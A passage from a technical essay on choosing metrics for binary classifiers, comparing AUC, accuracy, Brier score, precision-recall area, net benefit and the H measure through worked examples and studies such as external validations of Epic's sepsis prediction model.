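- If the costs are known when the model is chosen, or the threshold will never move, use accuracy.
- If nobody will know the costs even when the classifier is in use, the candidates are the mean absolute error and AUC.
- If users will know the costs by then and the scores are reliable probabilities, use the Brier score.
- If users will know the costs but the scores are not reliable, use the refinement loss when there is enough data to trust the convex hull, and AUC when there is not.

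The last case is the strongest practical argument for AUC on this list, but it assumes that users with poor probabilities and little data will flag a share equal to c. They could instead correct the probabilities. The same paper notes that isotonic regression tends to overfit when data are scarce, and that Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, then works better. For the naive Bayes model, any correction that brought the loss from flagging at 1 − c below 0.188 would beat the method based on shares. The bound is 0.095, about half that loss, so there is plenty of room for such an improvement.

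### Screening with a fixed capacity

Some users, such as screening programmes and fraud teams with limited staff, decide how many cases to flag. Hand and Anagnostopoulos say their criticism of the AUC as incoherent does not apply to these users. Such a team or programme may leave a case with a 0.91 probability of being positive unexamined because too many others have a higher probability. It can be rational to examine that case under one classifier but not under another that gives it the same probability.

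Under such a limit the error costs drop out of the comparison. If the user flags a share r, the false alarms make up r − π·TPR of the population, and the loss is

2c·π·(1 − TPR) + 2(1 − c)·(r − π·TPR) = 2c·π + 2(1 − c)·r − 2π·TPR.

Only the last term depends on the classifier, and it does not contain c, so the classifier that finds more positives among the flagged cases has the lower loss at every cost. The loss from a random flagged share is therefore linear in AUC for any distribution of costs, not only a uniform one, as long as the share does not depend on the cost. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues credit this observation to Hand himself.

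Hand and Anagnostopoulos object instead to the assumption that every share is equally likely. In a screening programme, this would mean assuming that staff are as likely to follow up almost everybody as almost nobody. They also note that a user who already knows the share doesn't need an average and can count the errors at that share. AUC is relevant only to someone who knows that a limit will apply but has no idea what it will be. They conclude that AUC is either incoherent or inappropriate, depending on how users set the threshold.

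A small change to the assumption makes A better than B. Suppose a clinic can follow up between one and four of the ten cases, each number being equally likely. A finds 1, 2, 2 and 2 positives, an average of 1.75 out of four. B finds 0, 1, 2 and 3, an average of 1.5, so the clinic should prefer A. Their AUCs are equal because the two find the same number on average when every capacity from none to ten is equally likely.

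Flores and colleagues make a similar point with a clinic that has ten doses of penicillin. Such limits are usually tight, so the top of the ranking matters most, but AUC weights all list lengths equally. They add that few classification problems have an explicit limit on quantity. Ranking measures became popular in fields where such conditions did hold. In psychology the experimenter fixed the proportion of positives, and in information retrieval a page held a fixed number of results. Machine learning researchers adopted these measures later, more to compare new methods than to judge a system in use.

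Most of the decisions described earlier have no such limit. Surgeons who use the ovarian tumour model apply the 10% threshold to each woman, regardless of the others in the clinic that month. A bank refuses a payment when fraud is too likely, however many others it has refused. When capacity does matter, the probability often matters too. For example, a fraud team may work down a list and stop once the remaining cases are not worth the time, so the share it flags changes from day to day.

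Researchers use AUC much more widely than these cases justify. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* reviews papers from ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health), and finds that accuracy and AUC dominate. When thresholds are uncertain and prevalence varies, it favours the Brier score and the log score, which assume that users act on the probabilities.

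### Accuracy under shifting prevalence

The readings so far keep the prevalence fixed and vary the costs or the flagged share. Flores and colleagues propose one in which both errors always cost the same and the prevalence changes. For example, a hospital might develop a model on one group of patients and use it on groups where the disease is rarer or more common. Flores and colleagues assume that the distribution of features within each class stays the same. The user can then adapt a calibrated model to the new prevalence by multiplying every patient's odds by the same factor, and flag patients whose adjusted probability is above 0.5.

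For such a model, AUC equals the average accuracy over a particular range of prevalences. To see this, start with a population in which half the cases are positive and let t be the calibrated score of a random case. Now move to a population with prevalence 1 − t. A case that had a score of t has a probability of exactly 0.5 there, so flagging at 0.5 in the new population means flagging at t on the old scale. The accuracy is

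(1 − t)·TPR(t) + t·(1 − FPR(t)).

Half the cases in the balanced population are positive, so the density of all scores is g(t) = ½·f₊(t) + ½·f₋(t). Calibration means that a share t of the cases with score t are positive, which gives t·g(t) = ½·f₊(t) and (1 − t)·g(t) = ½·f₋(t). The average accuracy over random t is therefore

½ ∫ TPR(t)·f₋(t) dt + ½ ∫ (1 − FPR(t))·f₊(t) dt.

Each integral is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative, so the average is ½·AUC + ½·AUC = AUC.

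The preprint by Flores and colleagues has an extra factor of ½ in this result, making AUC half the average accuracy. This is a mistake, because a perfect classifier has an accuracy of 1 at every prevalence, and its AUC would then be 0.5, the value for chance. The proof omits a factor of 4 when it moves to equal classes and a factor of ½ when it moves to the new prevalence, so its result is half what it should be. The correction doesn't affect the interpretation.

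In the population with chances of 0.6 and 0.2, AUC averages the model's accuracy over two prevalences, 31% and 73%. Rebalancing the classes turns the chances into 0.69 and 0.27, and 54% of the balanced population have the higher one. The model's accuracy is 0.69 at a prevalence of 31% and 0.73 at a prevalence of 73%. Weighting these by 54% and 46% gives 0.71, the AUC found before. If a model gives everybody the same chance, every case has a balanced score of 0.5, so the model's AUC is its accuracy at a prevalence of 50%, which is 0.5.

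So the prevalences, like the costs in Hand's derivation, come from the model's own scores. Flores and colleagues consider this a serious limitation, because the accuracies of two models trained on the same data are averaged over different populations. The user also can't choose the range of prevalences. A hospital that expects between 5% and 15% of its patients to have the disease learns little from accuracy at 31% and 73%. This interpretation also describes an ideally calibrated version of the model, so it doesn't account for the errors that a miscalibrated one will make when the prevalence changes.

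## Measuring performance at the conditions of use

A hospital or bank that knows its prevalence and its error costs can compute a classifier's loss directly, without averaging over conditions it will never face. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a missed positive costs k, so that c = k/(1 + k). These are the lowest total costs that classifiers A and B can reach on the ten cases:

| k | A: cases flagged | A: total cost | B: cases flagged | B: total cost |
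|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 or 7 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

Both areas are 0.75, but a user with k = 0.5 should choose A and a user with k = 1.5 should choose B.

### Crossing curves

The better choice changes with k because the ROC curves cross. A's curve has a corner at an FPR of 0 and a TPR of 1/2, where the user flags two cases. B's has a corner at 1/6 and 3/4, where the user flags four. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, compare such points by drawing lines of equal cost on the ROC plot. Two points cost the same if the line between them has a slope of (1 − π)/(π·k), which is 1.5/k in the example. The line between the two corners has a slope of (1/4)/(1/6) = 1.5, so they are equally good at k = 1. A larger k makes the equal-cost lines flatter, so B's corner is better than A's when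 k is above 1. From k = 2 the best point is a corner that both curves share, where the user flags seven cases and misses none.

Prevalence affects the slope of these lines as much as costs do. Provost and Fawcett take a population with five negatives for each positive. If the two errors cost the same, the slope is 5, and the best point is near the left edge of the plot. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5, and the best point is much further right, often on another classifier's curve.

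A user can choose without knowing k exactly. Drummond and Holte, in *Cost Curves* (2006), quote an argument that an average over all cost ratios is worthless to anyone who knows which side of the crossing point their own ratio is on. In the example, someone who is sure that a miss costs less than a false alarm should choose A, regardless of the AUC.

Someone who doesn't know even this much can keep both classifiers. Provost and Fawcett draw the convex hull around all the curves together and use whichever classifier touches it at the best point for the costs that turn out to apply. The hull around A and B has an area of 0.896, compared with 0.875 for A's own hull and 0.854 for B's. Combining the classifiers can also work better than using either one alone. If the FPR may not exceed 1/12, the user can toss a coin to decide whether to label A's top two cases or B's top four as positive, and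 will find 62.5% of the positives on average. Mixing two thresholds of a single classifier in the same way, the user would find 58% with A and 38% with B.

ROC curves often cross in practice. In *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*, Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998) looked for dominating classifiers, whose ROC curves are at least as high as every other curve at every FPR. They trained naive Bayes and nearest-neighbour classifiers, decision trees, and averaged ensembles of trees on ten public data sets. Only one, Vehicle, had a dominating classifier. On the Road data set, naive Bayes was best when the equal-cost slope was below 0.38, and the ensemble was best above that. Provost and Fawcett also found no dominating classifier in the curves that Bradley had published for six medical data sets.

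These counts make the practical problem look somewhat worse than it is. A classifier is no longer dominant if its curve dips even slightly below a rival's at any point, and sampling error alone can cause such a dip. Provost and Fawcett describe the result as very close on two of the ten data sets. Still, the classifier with the highest AUC is usually not the best one at every operating condition.

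### When positives are rare

Many users can tolerate only a very small FPR, but the AUC depends little on that part of the curve. The region between FPRs of 0 and 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the area.

Suppose the scores follow a bell curve in each class. The negatives have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the positives have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. The difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's then has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²), so

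AUC = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. An AUC of 0.95 requires μ = 1.645·√(1 + σ²). A threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of the negatives, and the TPR there is Φ((μ − 2.326)/σ). Other thresholds work the same way. For three classifiers with an AUC of 0.95, the results are these:

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score of positives (μ) | 1.84 | 2.33 | 3.68 |
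| TPR at 1% FPR | 16% | 50% | 75% |
| TPR at 10% FPR | 87% | 85% | 88% |
| TPR at 20% FPR | 98% | 93% | 92% |
| Precision at 1% FPR, prevalence 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 4.8% | 7.0% |

With σ = 0.5, the positives cluster around 1.84. Most of them outrank nearly all the negatives, but few outrank the top 1% of negatives. With σ = 2, many positives score far above every negative, while some score among typical negatives. These strengths and weaknesses cancel exactly in the AUC, and the three classifiers have almost the same true positive rate at an FPR of 10%.

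Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive:

precision = π·TPR / [π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR].

In 100,000 cases with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, there are 100 positives and 99,900 negatives. An FPR of 1% produces 999 false alarms. The classifier with σ = 1 finds 50 positives, so its precision is 50/1,049, or about 5%. Even a classifier that found all 100 positives would have a precision of only 9% at this FPR. To make half of the flagged cases positive, the user would have to raise the σ = 1 classifier's threshold until it found only about seven of the 100 positives.

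### Fixing the false positive rate

The simplest remedy is to fix the highest acceptable FPR in advance and compare TPRs at that limit. The user has to choose the limit, and the result can depend heavily on it. A has the higher TPR when the limit is 0, and B does when it is 1/6.

Even an FPR limit of 1% can be too loose. A team that examines 100,000 cases and can handle 100 false alarms needs an FPR of 0.1%, at which the σ = 1 classifier has a TPR of 22%. Estimating the TPR at such a low FPR takes many negatives. In a test set with 1,000 negatives, the threshold for an FPR of 1% depends on the ten highest-scoring negatives, and the threshold for 0.1% depends on only one.

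Some users fix the TPR instead, for example because they want to find at least 90% of cancers. Van Calster and colleagues object that this can imply very different decision thresholds, depending on the prevalence and the specificity. For the σ = 1 classifier at a TPR of 90%, a case at the threshold has 0.76 times the population's odds of being positive. The threshold is therefore a probability of 25% when the prevalence is 30%, but 0.08% when the prevalence is 1 in 1,000. At the lower threshold, the user accepts about 1,300 false alarms to find one more positive.

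The partial area summarises the TPR over a range of FPRs rather than at a single one. Its maximum is the width of the range, and dividing by that width gives the average TPR. For FPRs from 0 to 1/3, the average is 0.5 for A and 0.375 for B. From 0 to 1/2, both averages are 0.5. From 1/6 to 1/2, the average is 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B. The choice of range can therefore change which classifier scores higher, so a researcher who picks it after seeing the curves can favour either one.

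The partial area makes sense for a user who knows the range in which the FPR will lie but not where in that range. Van Calster and colleagues see no basis for it in decision theory, because a limit on sensitivity or specificity only indirectly reflects how harmful errors are. For the ADNEX model, ignoring sensitivities below 0.8, they compute a partial area of 0.14 out of a possible 0.2. A surgeon could not use this number to make a decision.

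### Working to a fixed capacity

When a team can examine only K cases, the natural measure is the precision among the K highest scores. For K = 4, this precision is 50% with A and 75% with B.

The best classifier depends on the size of the intake as well as on K. Provost and Fawcett point out that a team with fixed capacity may have to switch classifiers when it gets more cases to choose from. If a clinic can follow up four patients and ten arrive, it should use B. If twenty patients of the same kind arrive, the four it can follow up are the top fifth of the list, and it should use A because it would expect four positives from A and two from B.

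In another example from Provost and Fawcett, two classifiers rank 100 cases, half of them positive. One puts 20 of the positives at the top and the other 80 cases in random order below them. The second puts 20 of the negatives at the bottom and the other 80 cases in random order above them. Both have an AUC of 0.7, but the first is better for selecting fewer than 50 cases and the second for selecting more than 50.

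Researchers who have no real review capacity to work from sometimes assume one. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a method for data with few positives, flags as many cases as there are positives, which makes precision and TPR equal. In its credit card fraud data, this means flagging the top 0.17% of cases. The rule is convenient for comparing methods that come without thresholds, but it doesn't account for how many cases a fraud team can examine or what the errors cost.

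### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and colleagues developed a measure for doctors that starts from the probability at which they would act. If they treat a patient whose risk is at least t, they accept up to (1 − t)/t unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. Net benefit uses this exchange rate to subtract the false alarms from the true positives:

net benefit = π·TPR − (1 − π)·FPR·t/(1 − t).

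With t = 1 − c, net benefit equals π − L/c, where L is the expected loss, so at a given cost and prevalence it ranks classifiers the same way as the expected loss. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, and treating everybody has a net benefit of π − (1 − π)·t/(1 − t), which can be hard to beat.

At the 10% threshold, for example, the ovarian tumour model flagged 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 with benign ones. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.443, compared with 0.428 for giving every woman advanced surgery. The model is better, as Van Calster and colleagues report, but by only 0.014, which is equivalent to about 130 fewer unnecessary operations per 1,000 women with no more malignant tumours missed. The AUC of 0.91 does not show how small this margin is. The margin is small because nearly half the tumours were malignant and a missed one counts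 nine times as much as an unnecessary operation.

Net benefit also depends on calibration at the threshold. Suppose A and B both give their cases the probabilities used earlier, from 0.9 down to 0.05, and the user flags cases at t = 0.4, which corresponds to k = 1.5. With A, the five flagged cases are two positives and three negatives, for a net benefit of 0.2 − 0.3 × 2/3 = 0. With B, they are three positives and two negatives, for a net benefit of 0.17. The best thresholds for k = 1.5 would give net benefits of 0.20 for A and 0.23 for B. Until someone corrects A's probabilities, using it at t = 0.4 is no better than flagging everyone or no one, which also gives zero.

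The tumour model underestimates risk, as there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Van Calster and colleagues also compute its expected cost, counting 9 for a missed malignant tumour and 1 for an unnecessary operation, at the threshold that works best for the data. That threshold was 6%, with a cost of 0.35 per woman. At 10%, the threshold these costs imply when probabilities are accurate, the cost works out at 0.38. Reporting both costs shows how much a hospital could gain by recalibrating, although the 6% threshold looks slightly better than it should because it was chosen using the same 894 women.

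*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, by Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, compares two tests with the same AUC, 0.725. One has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, and the other has the reverse. In the paper's hypothetical example, the tests are used to detect cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, which 20% of patients have. Missing it is far worse than removing healthy nodes, so the threshold t is set at 5%. The sensitive test then has a net benefit of 0.169 and the specific one 0.098. Operating on everyone gives 0.158, so using the specific test is worse than operating on everyone without testing. At t = 20%, both tests have a net benefit of 0.09.

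The specific test has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.117 against 0.139, even when each test result is assigned its correct probability. The Brier score averages over every possible cost, and the doctors in this example have ruled most of them out. The result is therefore better described as a measure of performance over a wider range of costs than as the failure of the Brier score that Assel and colleagues take it to be.

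Doctors seldom agree on one value of t. A decision curve therefore plots net benefit against t over a range that clinicians consider reasonable, along with lines for treating everyone and treating no one. For the tumour model the range was 5% to 40%, and the model was above both lines throughout. When two models' curves cross within the range, the plot doesn't show which model is better overall. Flores and colleagues note that advocates of decision curves have avoided summarizing them by an area, and instead propose an average over a bounded range of conditions, using a version of the log score.

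Net benefit measured at one hospital also doesn't apply to another where the disease is rarer. If the distribution of scores within each class is the same at both, reweighting the test cases corrects the estimate. Flores and colleagues multiply each positive's weight by π/π₀ and each negative's by (1 − π)/(1 − π₀), where π₀ is the prevalence in the test data and π the prevalence where doctors will use the model. Suppose only 10% of tumours were malignant, and surgeons kept the cut-off that flagged 95% of the malignant and 36% of the benign tumours. The net benefit would be 0.060, compared with zero for operating on everyone. The model would be more useful there than where the researchers tested it. Surgeons could do better by adjusting the probabilities to the new prevalence before applying the 10% threshold, as Flores and colleagues recommend.

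Outside medicine, the same calculation appears under other names. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) defines a weighted accuracy that counts each positive c times and each negative 1 − c times. It runs from 0 to 1 and ranks classifiers exactly as their total cost does. In the paper's example, a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, so c is 0.9, and 20 of 100 cases are positive. A classifier that flags nobody has an ordinary accuracy of 80% and a weighted accuracy of 31%. A classifier that finds 15 of the positives and raises 30 false alarms has an ordinary accuracy of 65% and a weighted accuracy of 71%.

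All these measures need someone to state what errors cost, or at least a range.

### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Many machine learning researchers replace the ROC curve with a precision-recall curve when positives are rare. This curve plots precision against recall (another name for the TPR). The usual estimate of the area under it (AUPRC) is the average precision, which is the mean of the precisions at each positive case's score. A's positives are in positions 1, 2, 6 and 7, so its average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/6 + 4/7)/4 = 0.77. B's are in positions 2, 3, 4 and 7, which gives 0.62.

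If we again replace each negative with a hundred copies, the AUCs stay at 0.75, but A's average precision becomes 0.51 and B's becomes 0.02. A still ranks two positives at the top of the list, while B ranks a hundred negatives above its first positive. Anyone who checks the list by hand from the top would want a measure that reflects this difference, which is the strongest argument for using AUPRC.

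The opposing view is that AUPRC is a different weighting of the same curve, and that a rare positive class is not enough reason to use it. At a given prevalence, the formula for precision turns every point on the ROC curve into a point on the precision-recall curve. A lower FPR at the same TPR always means higher precision, so a classifier that dominates on one plot dominates on the other. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) uses the same reasoning to prove that the true probabilities give the highest precision at every recall, and therefore the highest AUPRC. They also give the highest AUC. The two measures can rank classifiers differently only when the classifiers fall short of this ideal, because the measures weight ranking errors differently.

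McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, work out the difference. Let t be the score of a random positive case. Then

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t),

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of FPR(t)/q(t),

where q(t) is the share of all cases that the classifier flags at t. AUC counts all false positives equally. AUPRC divides by the flagged share, so a false positive near the top of the list, where the user has flagged few cases, counts for much more.

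The effect appears in B, which has two places where a negative is directly above a positive. Swapping either the top pair or the pair in positions 6 and 7 raises the AUC by 1/24, but the average precision rises by 0.125 for the top pair and by 0.024 for the lower one. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, fixing any such mistake raises AUC by the same amount, while fixing a higher-scored mistake raises AUPRC more, whatever the prevalence.

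They conclude that the choice between AUC and AUPRC should depend on how people will use the classifier. They recommend AUPRC for a laboratory that can test only the most promising drug molecules, and AUC for comparing models with no particular use in mind or when missed cases are the worse error. Their own argument only partly supports AUC in that last case. It implies that a metric for a screening programme that must not miss cancers should reward corrections low on the list more than corrections at the top, and AUC rewards them equally. AUC suits such a programme better than AUPRC does, but net benefit at a low threshold suits it better than either.

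Their other objection concerns fairness. When one group has many more positives than another, its members tend to fill the top of the list, so AUPRC mostly rewards improvements within that group. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, repeatedly making the small change to the ranking that most raised the chosen measure. Under AUC, both groups' rankings improved together. Under AUPRC, the high-prevalence group's ranking improved more, and in the more realistic version of the simulation the other group's AUC fell. On four real data sets, split by sex and by race, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. The bias towards the high-prevalence group grew with the difference in prevalence (a rank correlation of 0.905 over eight comparisons). The differences on real data were mild. The proof also assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated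 for the low-prevalence group.

They also searched 1.5 million papers, with help from a language model, for the claim that AUPRC is better under class imbalance. They found it in 424 papers, of which 167 cited no source for it. Of the other 257, 135 cited only works that do not make the claim. The work cited most often argues that the precision-recall *curve* can be more informative when classes are unbalanced, but it does not recommend the area under the curve.

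Van Calster and colleagues also object to using AUPRC in medicine, because it depends on prevalence, has no clear interpretation and leaves out the patients correctly classified as negative. A low AUPRC next to a high AUC does not show that the AUC is inflated, because the two measure different things.

*VAE-Inf* still prefers AUPRC to AUC, arguing that a large improvement in finding rare positives may barely change the AUC. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compares methods for predicting connections in networks, where absent links far outnumber real ones. On many of its networks, AUC and AUPRC ranked the methods quite differently once there were ten negatives for each positive, and it recommends AUPRC as the first choice. But disagreement between two measures doesn't show which is right. The more useful result is that conclusions from test sets with equal numbers of positives and negatives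 may not hold at realistic proportions. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) lists many proposed alternatives to AUC and notes the same two properties of average precision, that it depends on prevalence and emphasizes the top of the ranking.

When events are rare, users often have a low tolerance for false alarms, because even a small FPR in a large population produces many of them. AUPRC is therefore often a sensible measure for rare events, and the advocates' experience is compatible with the critics' proofs. But AUPRC's weights depend on the share of cases that each classifier flags, not on the consequences of errors or the number of cases a user can handle. With a hundred copies of each negative, a user who must find all four positives has to flag 304 cases with either A or B. The classifiers are equally good for that user, although one has an average precision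 28 times as high as the other.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within days, and early treatment helps. Epic Systems, whose software runs the patient records of many US hospitals, sells a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the first version by 2021. That year, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, by researchers at the University of Michigan, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the study found an AUC of 0.63.

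At an alert score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of all stays, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Its TPR was 33% at an FPR of 17%. The precision was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

The gap between the two AUCs came mainly from what counted as a positive and when. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh says that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model can then score well by recognizing cases that doctors have already recognized. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh's criticism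 is that Epic's AUC measures something of little use to a hospital; he does not say that Epic miscalculated it. The result was not limited to Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies of the model, covering about 920,000 patients or stays, and finds an AUC of 0.65, though results varied widely between hospitals.

Epic released a second version in 2022, and its AUC is much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems after each had tuned the model to its own records. They set the threshold at each site so that the TPR was 60%:

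| Health system | Sepsis incidence | AUC | FPR | Precision | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% | 29 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% | 35 |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but an alert there was less likely to be correct than one in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The threshold needed for the same TPR ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different TPR.

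These figures count each patient once, using the first score to cross the threshold, but nurses and doctors see the alerts as they arrive. When Wong and colleagues evaluated every score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUCs fell to 0.75–0.86 and the precision to 2–4%.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned second version of a sepsis model on 31,951 stays in three Boston-area hospitals, without showing the scores to staff. The results depended heavily on the unit of analysis. Counting each stay once gave an AUC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5%, or six false alerts for each true one. Judging the scores hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours, gave an average AUC of 0.62 and a precision of 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

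The higher AUC depends on a choice that clinicians could not make at the bedside, because it requires knowing whether the patient will develop sepsis. For patients who developed sepsis, the analysis took the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored earlier false alarms. For the others, it took the highest score of the whole stay. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off a false alarm, since their median stay was under five hours, compared with almost seven days for those with it. Tuttle and colleagues conclude that this AUC does not correspond to any coherent clinical decision. The hourly figure also depends on arbitrary settings, such as the eight-hour horizon, and local tuning may explain part of the difference from Wong and colleagues' results.

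Many hospitals mute the alert for some hours after it fires to spare their staff repeated alarms. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC dropped to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They think this happens because patients who go on to develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early, which silences the alert when it could have helped.

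## Choosing a measure and comparing classifiers with it

Researchers who publish a new method usually don't know the costs and prevalence its users will face, and neither does a company that sells one model to hundreds of hospitals. They have to average performance over many possible costs and prevalences. The possible averages differ in the weight they give to each cost and in whether they penalize inaccurate probabilities, so they can rank the same classifiers differently.

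### Cost curves and the H measure

A cost curve plots the lowest loss a classifier allows against the cost proportion c. Drummond and Holte draw these curves on axes that combine costs with prevalence, but when prevalence is fixed, as in the ten-case example, c alone is enough. Here are some points on the curves of classifiers A and B, and on the curve of a user with no classifier, who can only flag everybody or nobody:

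| c | No classifier | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A halves the loss at every c. B doesn't reduce the loss when c is 0.25 or less, and it beats A only when c is between 1/2 and 2/3.

Hand's H measure turns such a curve into one number. The evaluator chooses a weight for every c, uses the weights to average the loss with and without the classifier, and computes

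H = 1 − (average loss with the classifier) / (average loss without it).

H is 0 for a useless classifier and 1 for a perfect one. As standard weights Hand proposed the Beta(2,2) distribution, whose density 6c(1 − c) peaks at c = 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. A's loss is 0.2c up to c = 0.6 and 0.3(1 − c) above that, so its average is

∫₀^0.6 0.2c·6c(1 − c) dc + ∫₀.₆^1 0.3(1 − c)·6c(1 − c) dc = 0.048 + 0.027 = 0.074.

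B's average is 0.085, and the average without a classifier is 0.149. H is therefore 0.50 for A and 0.43 for B, although their AUCs are equal. H uses the same weights for both classifiers, so Hand's objection that AUC measures each classifier by a different standard does not apply to it.

The standard weights changed a few years later. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, report that researchers had written to them about data with very few positives, in one case 0.032%. Weights centred on equal costs make little sense for such data, because a classifier that flagged nobody would have almost no loss. Missing a positive is also often much worse than a false alarm. In card fraud, for example, a false alarm may lead to a phone call from the bank, while a missed fraud can cost thousands of dollars. Hand and Anagnostopoulos therefore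 moved the peak of the weights from c = 0.5 to c = 1 − π. If there are a thousand legitimate payments for each fraudulent one, the peak is where a missed fraud is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm. The new weights are Beta(2 − π, 1 + π). The published formula has the two parameters in the opposite order, because there c stands for the cost of a false alarm. Hand and Anagnostopoulos say that the new weights reduce to the old Beta(2,2) when the classes are equal, but the formula gives the slightly flatter Beta(1.5,1.5).

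For A and B the new weights are Beta(1.6,1.4), and H is again 0.50 and 0.43. However, Hand and Anagnostopoulos also let the evaluator set how sharply the weights concentrate around the peak, with a number k that is 3 by default. With the peak at c = 0.6, the choice of k decides which classifier comes first:

| k | H of A | H of B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (default) | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 22 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
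| All weight on c = 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

A's H never changes, because A halves the loss at every c. In the last row, H equals the Youden index, which is the largest difference between TPR and FPR at any threshold. The new standard weights thus peak at exactly the cost implicit in the Youden index, and that cost depends on the prevalence. This is hard to defend, because a missed cancer does not become less serious when doctors move a test from a screening programme to a hospital where cancer is common. The old Beta(2,2) weights were the same for every population, but the new ones differ between populations with different prevalences, so readers can't directly compare H values from those populations.

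One can object that H is only the area under a cost curve with another arbitrary weighting. Hand and Anagnostopoulos largely concede this, describing an "intrinsic and fundamental arbitrariness" in the choice. They recommend reporting H twice, once with weights that reflect the researcher's own beliefs about costs and once with the standard weights. The first number is useful. The second is comparable across classifiers on the same problem, which is an improvement on a loss averaged with AUC's weights, but it is relevant to a user only if the standard weights are concentrated near that user's costs.

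Like the AUC, H has the limitation that it depends only on the order of the scores, because it is calculated as if the user finds the best threshold for every cost. Dividing all of A's probabilities by ten leaves H at 0.50 and the AUC at 0.75.

### Splitting a score into miscalibration and discrimination

Proper scores such as the Brier score do penalize inaccurate probabilities, but a single Brier score doesn't show whether a forecast is poor because the probabilities are wrong or because the ranking is. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, separate the two by scoring three sets of forecasts: the original probabilities, the same probabilities after recalibration by isotonic regression, and a constant forecast equal to the observed frequency of positives. Then

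score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is what recalibration saves. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecast is than the constant one. Uncertainty is the score of the constant forecast, which is the same for every classifier on the same data. With the probabilities used earlier, the split of the Brier score looks like this:

| | A | B | A divided by ten |
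|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Miscalibration | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Discrimination | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Dividing A's probabilities by ten triples its miscalibration but doesn't change its discrimination. A and B are about equally miscalibrated, so nearly all of the difference between their Brier scores comes from discrimination. With only ten cases, the estimates of both miscalibration and discrimination are too large, because isotonic regression fits chance patterns in the sample.

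Dividing the discrimination part by the uncertainty gives H with equal weight on every c. This is because the recalibrated Brier score is twice the average loss of a user who sets the best threshold for each c, when every c is equally likely, and the constant forecast's Brier score is twice the same average without a classifier. This H is 0.50 for A and 0.41 for B.

Dimitriadis and colleagues apply the split to forecasts of solar flares, which can disrupt communications on Earth. They compare daily forecasts for 577 days in 2016 and 2017, on 30% of which a flare of class C1.0 or stronger occurred. These are four of the forecasts:

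| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA (United States) | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.449 |
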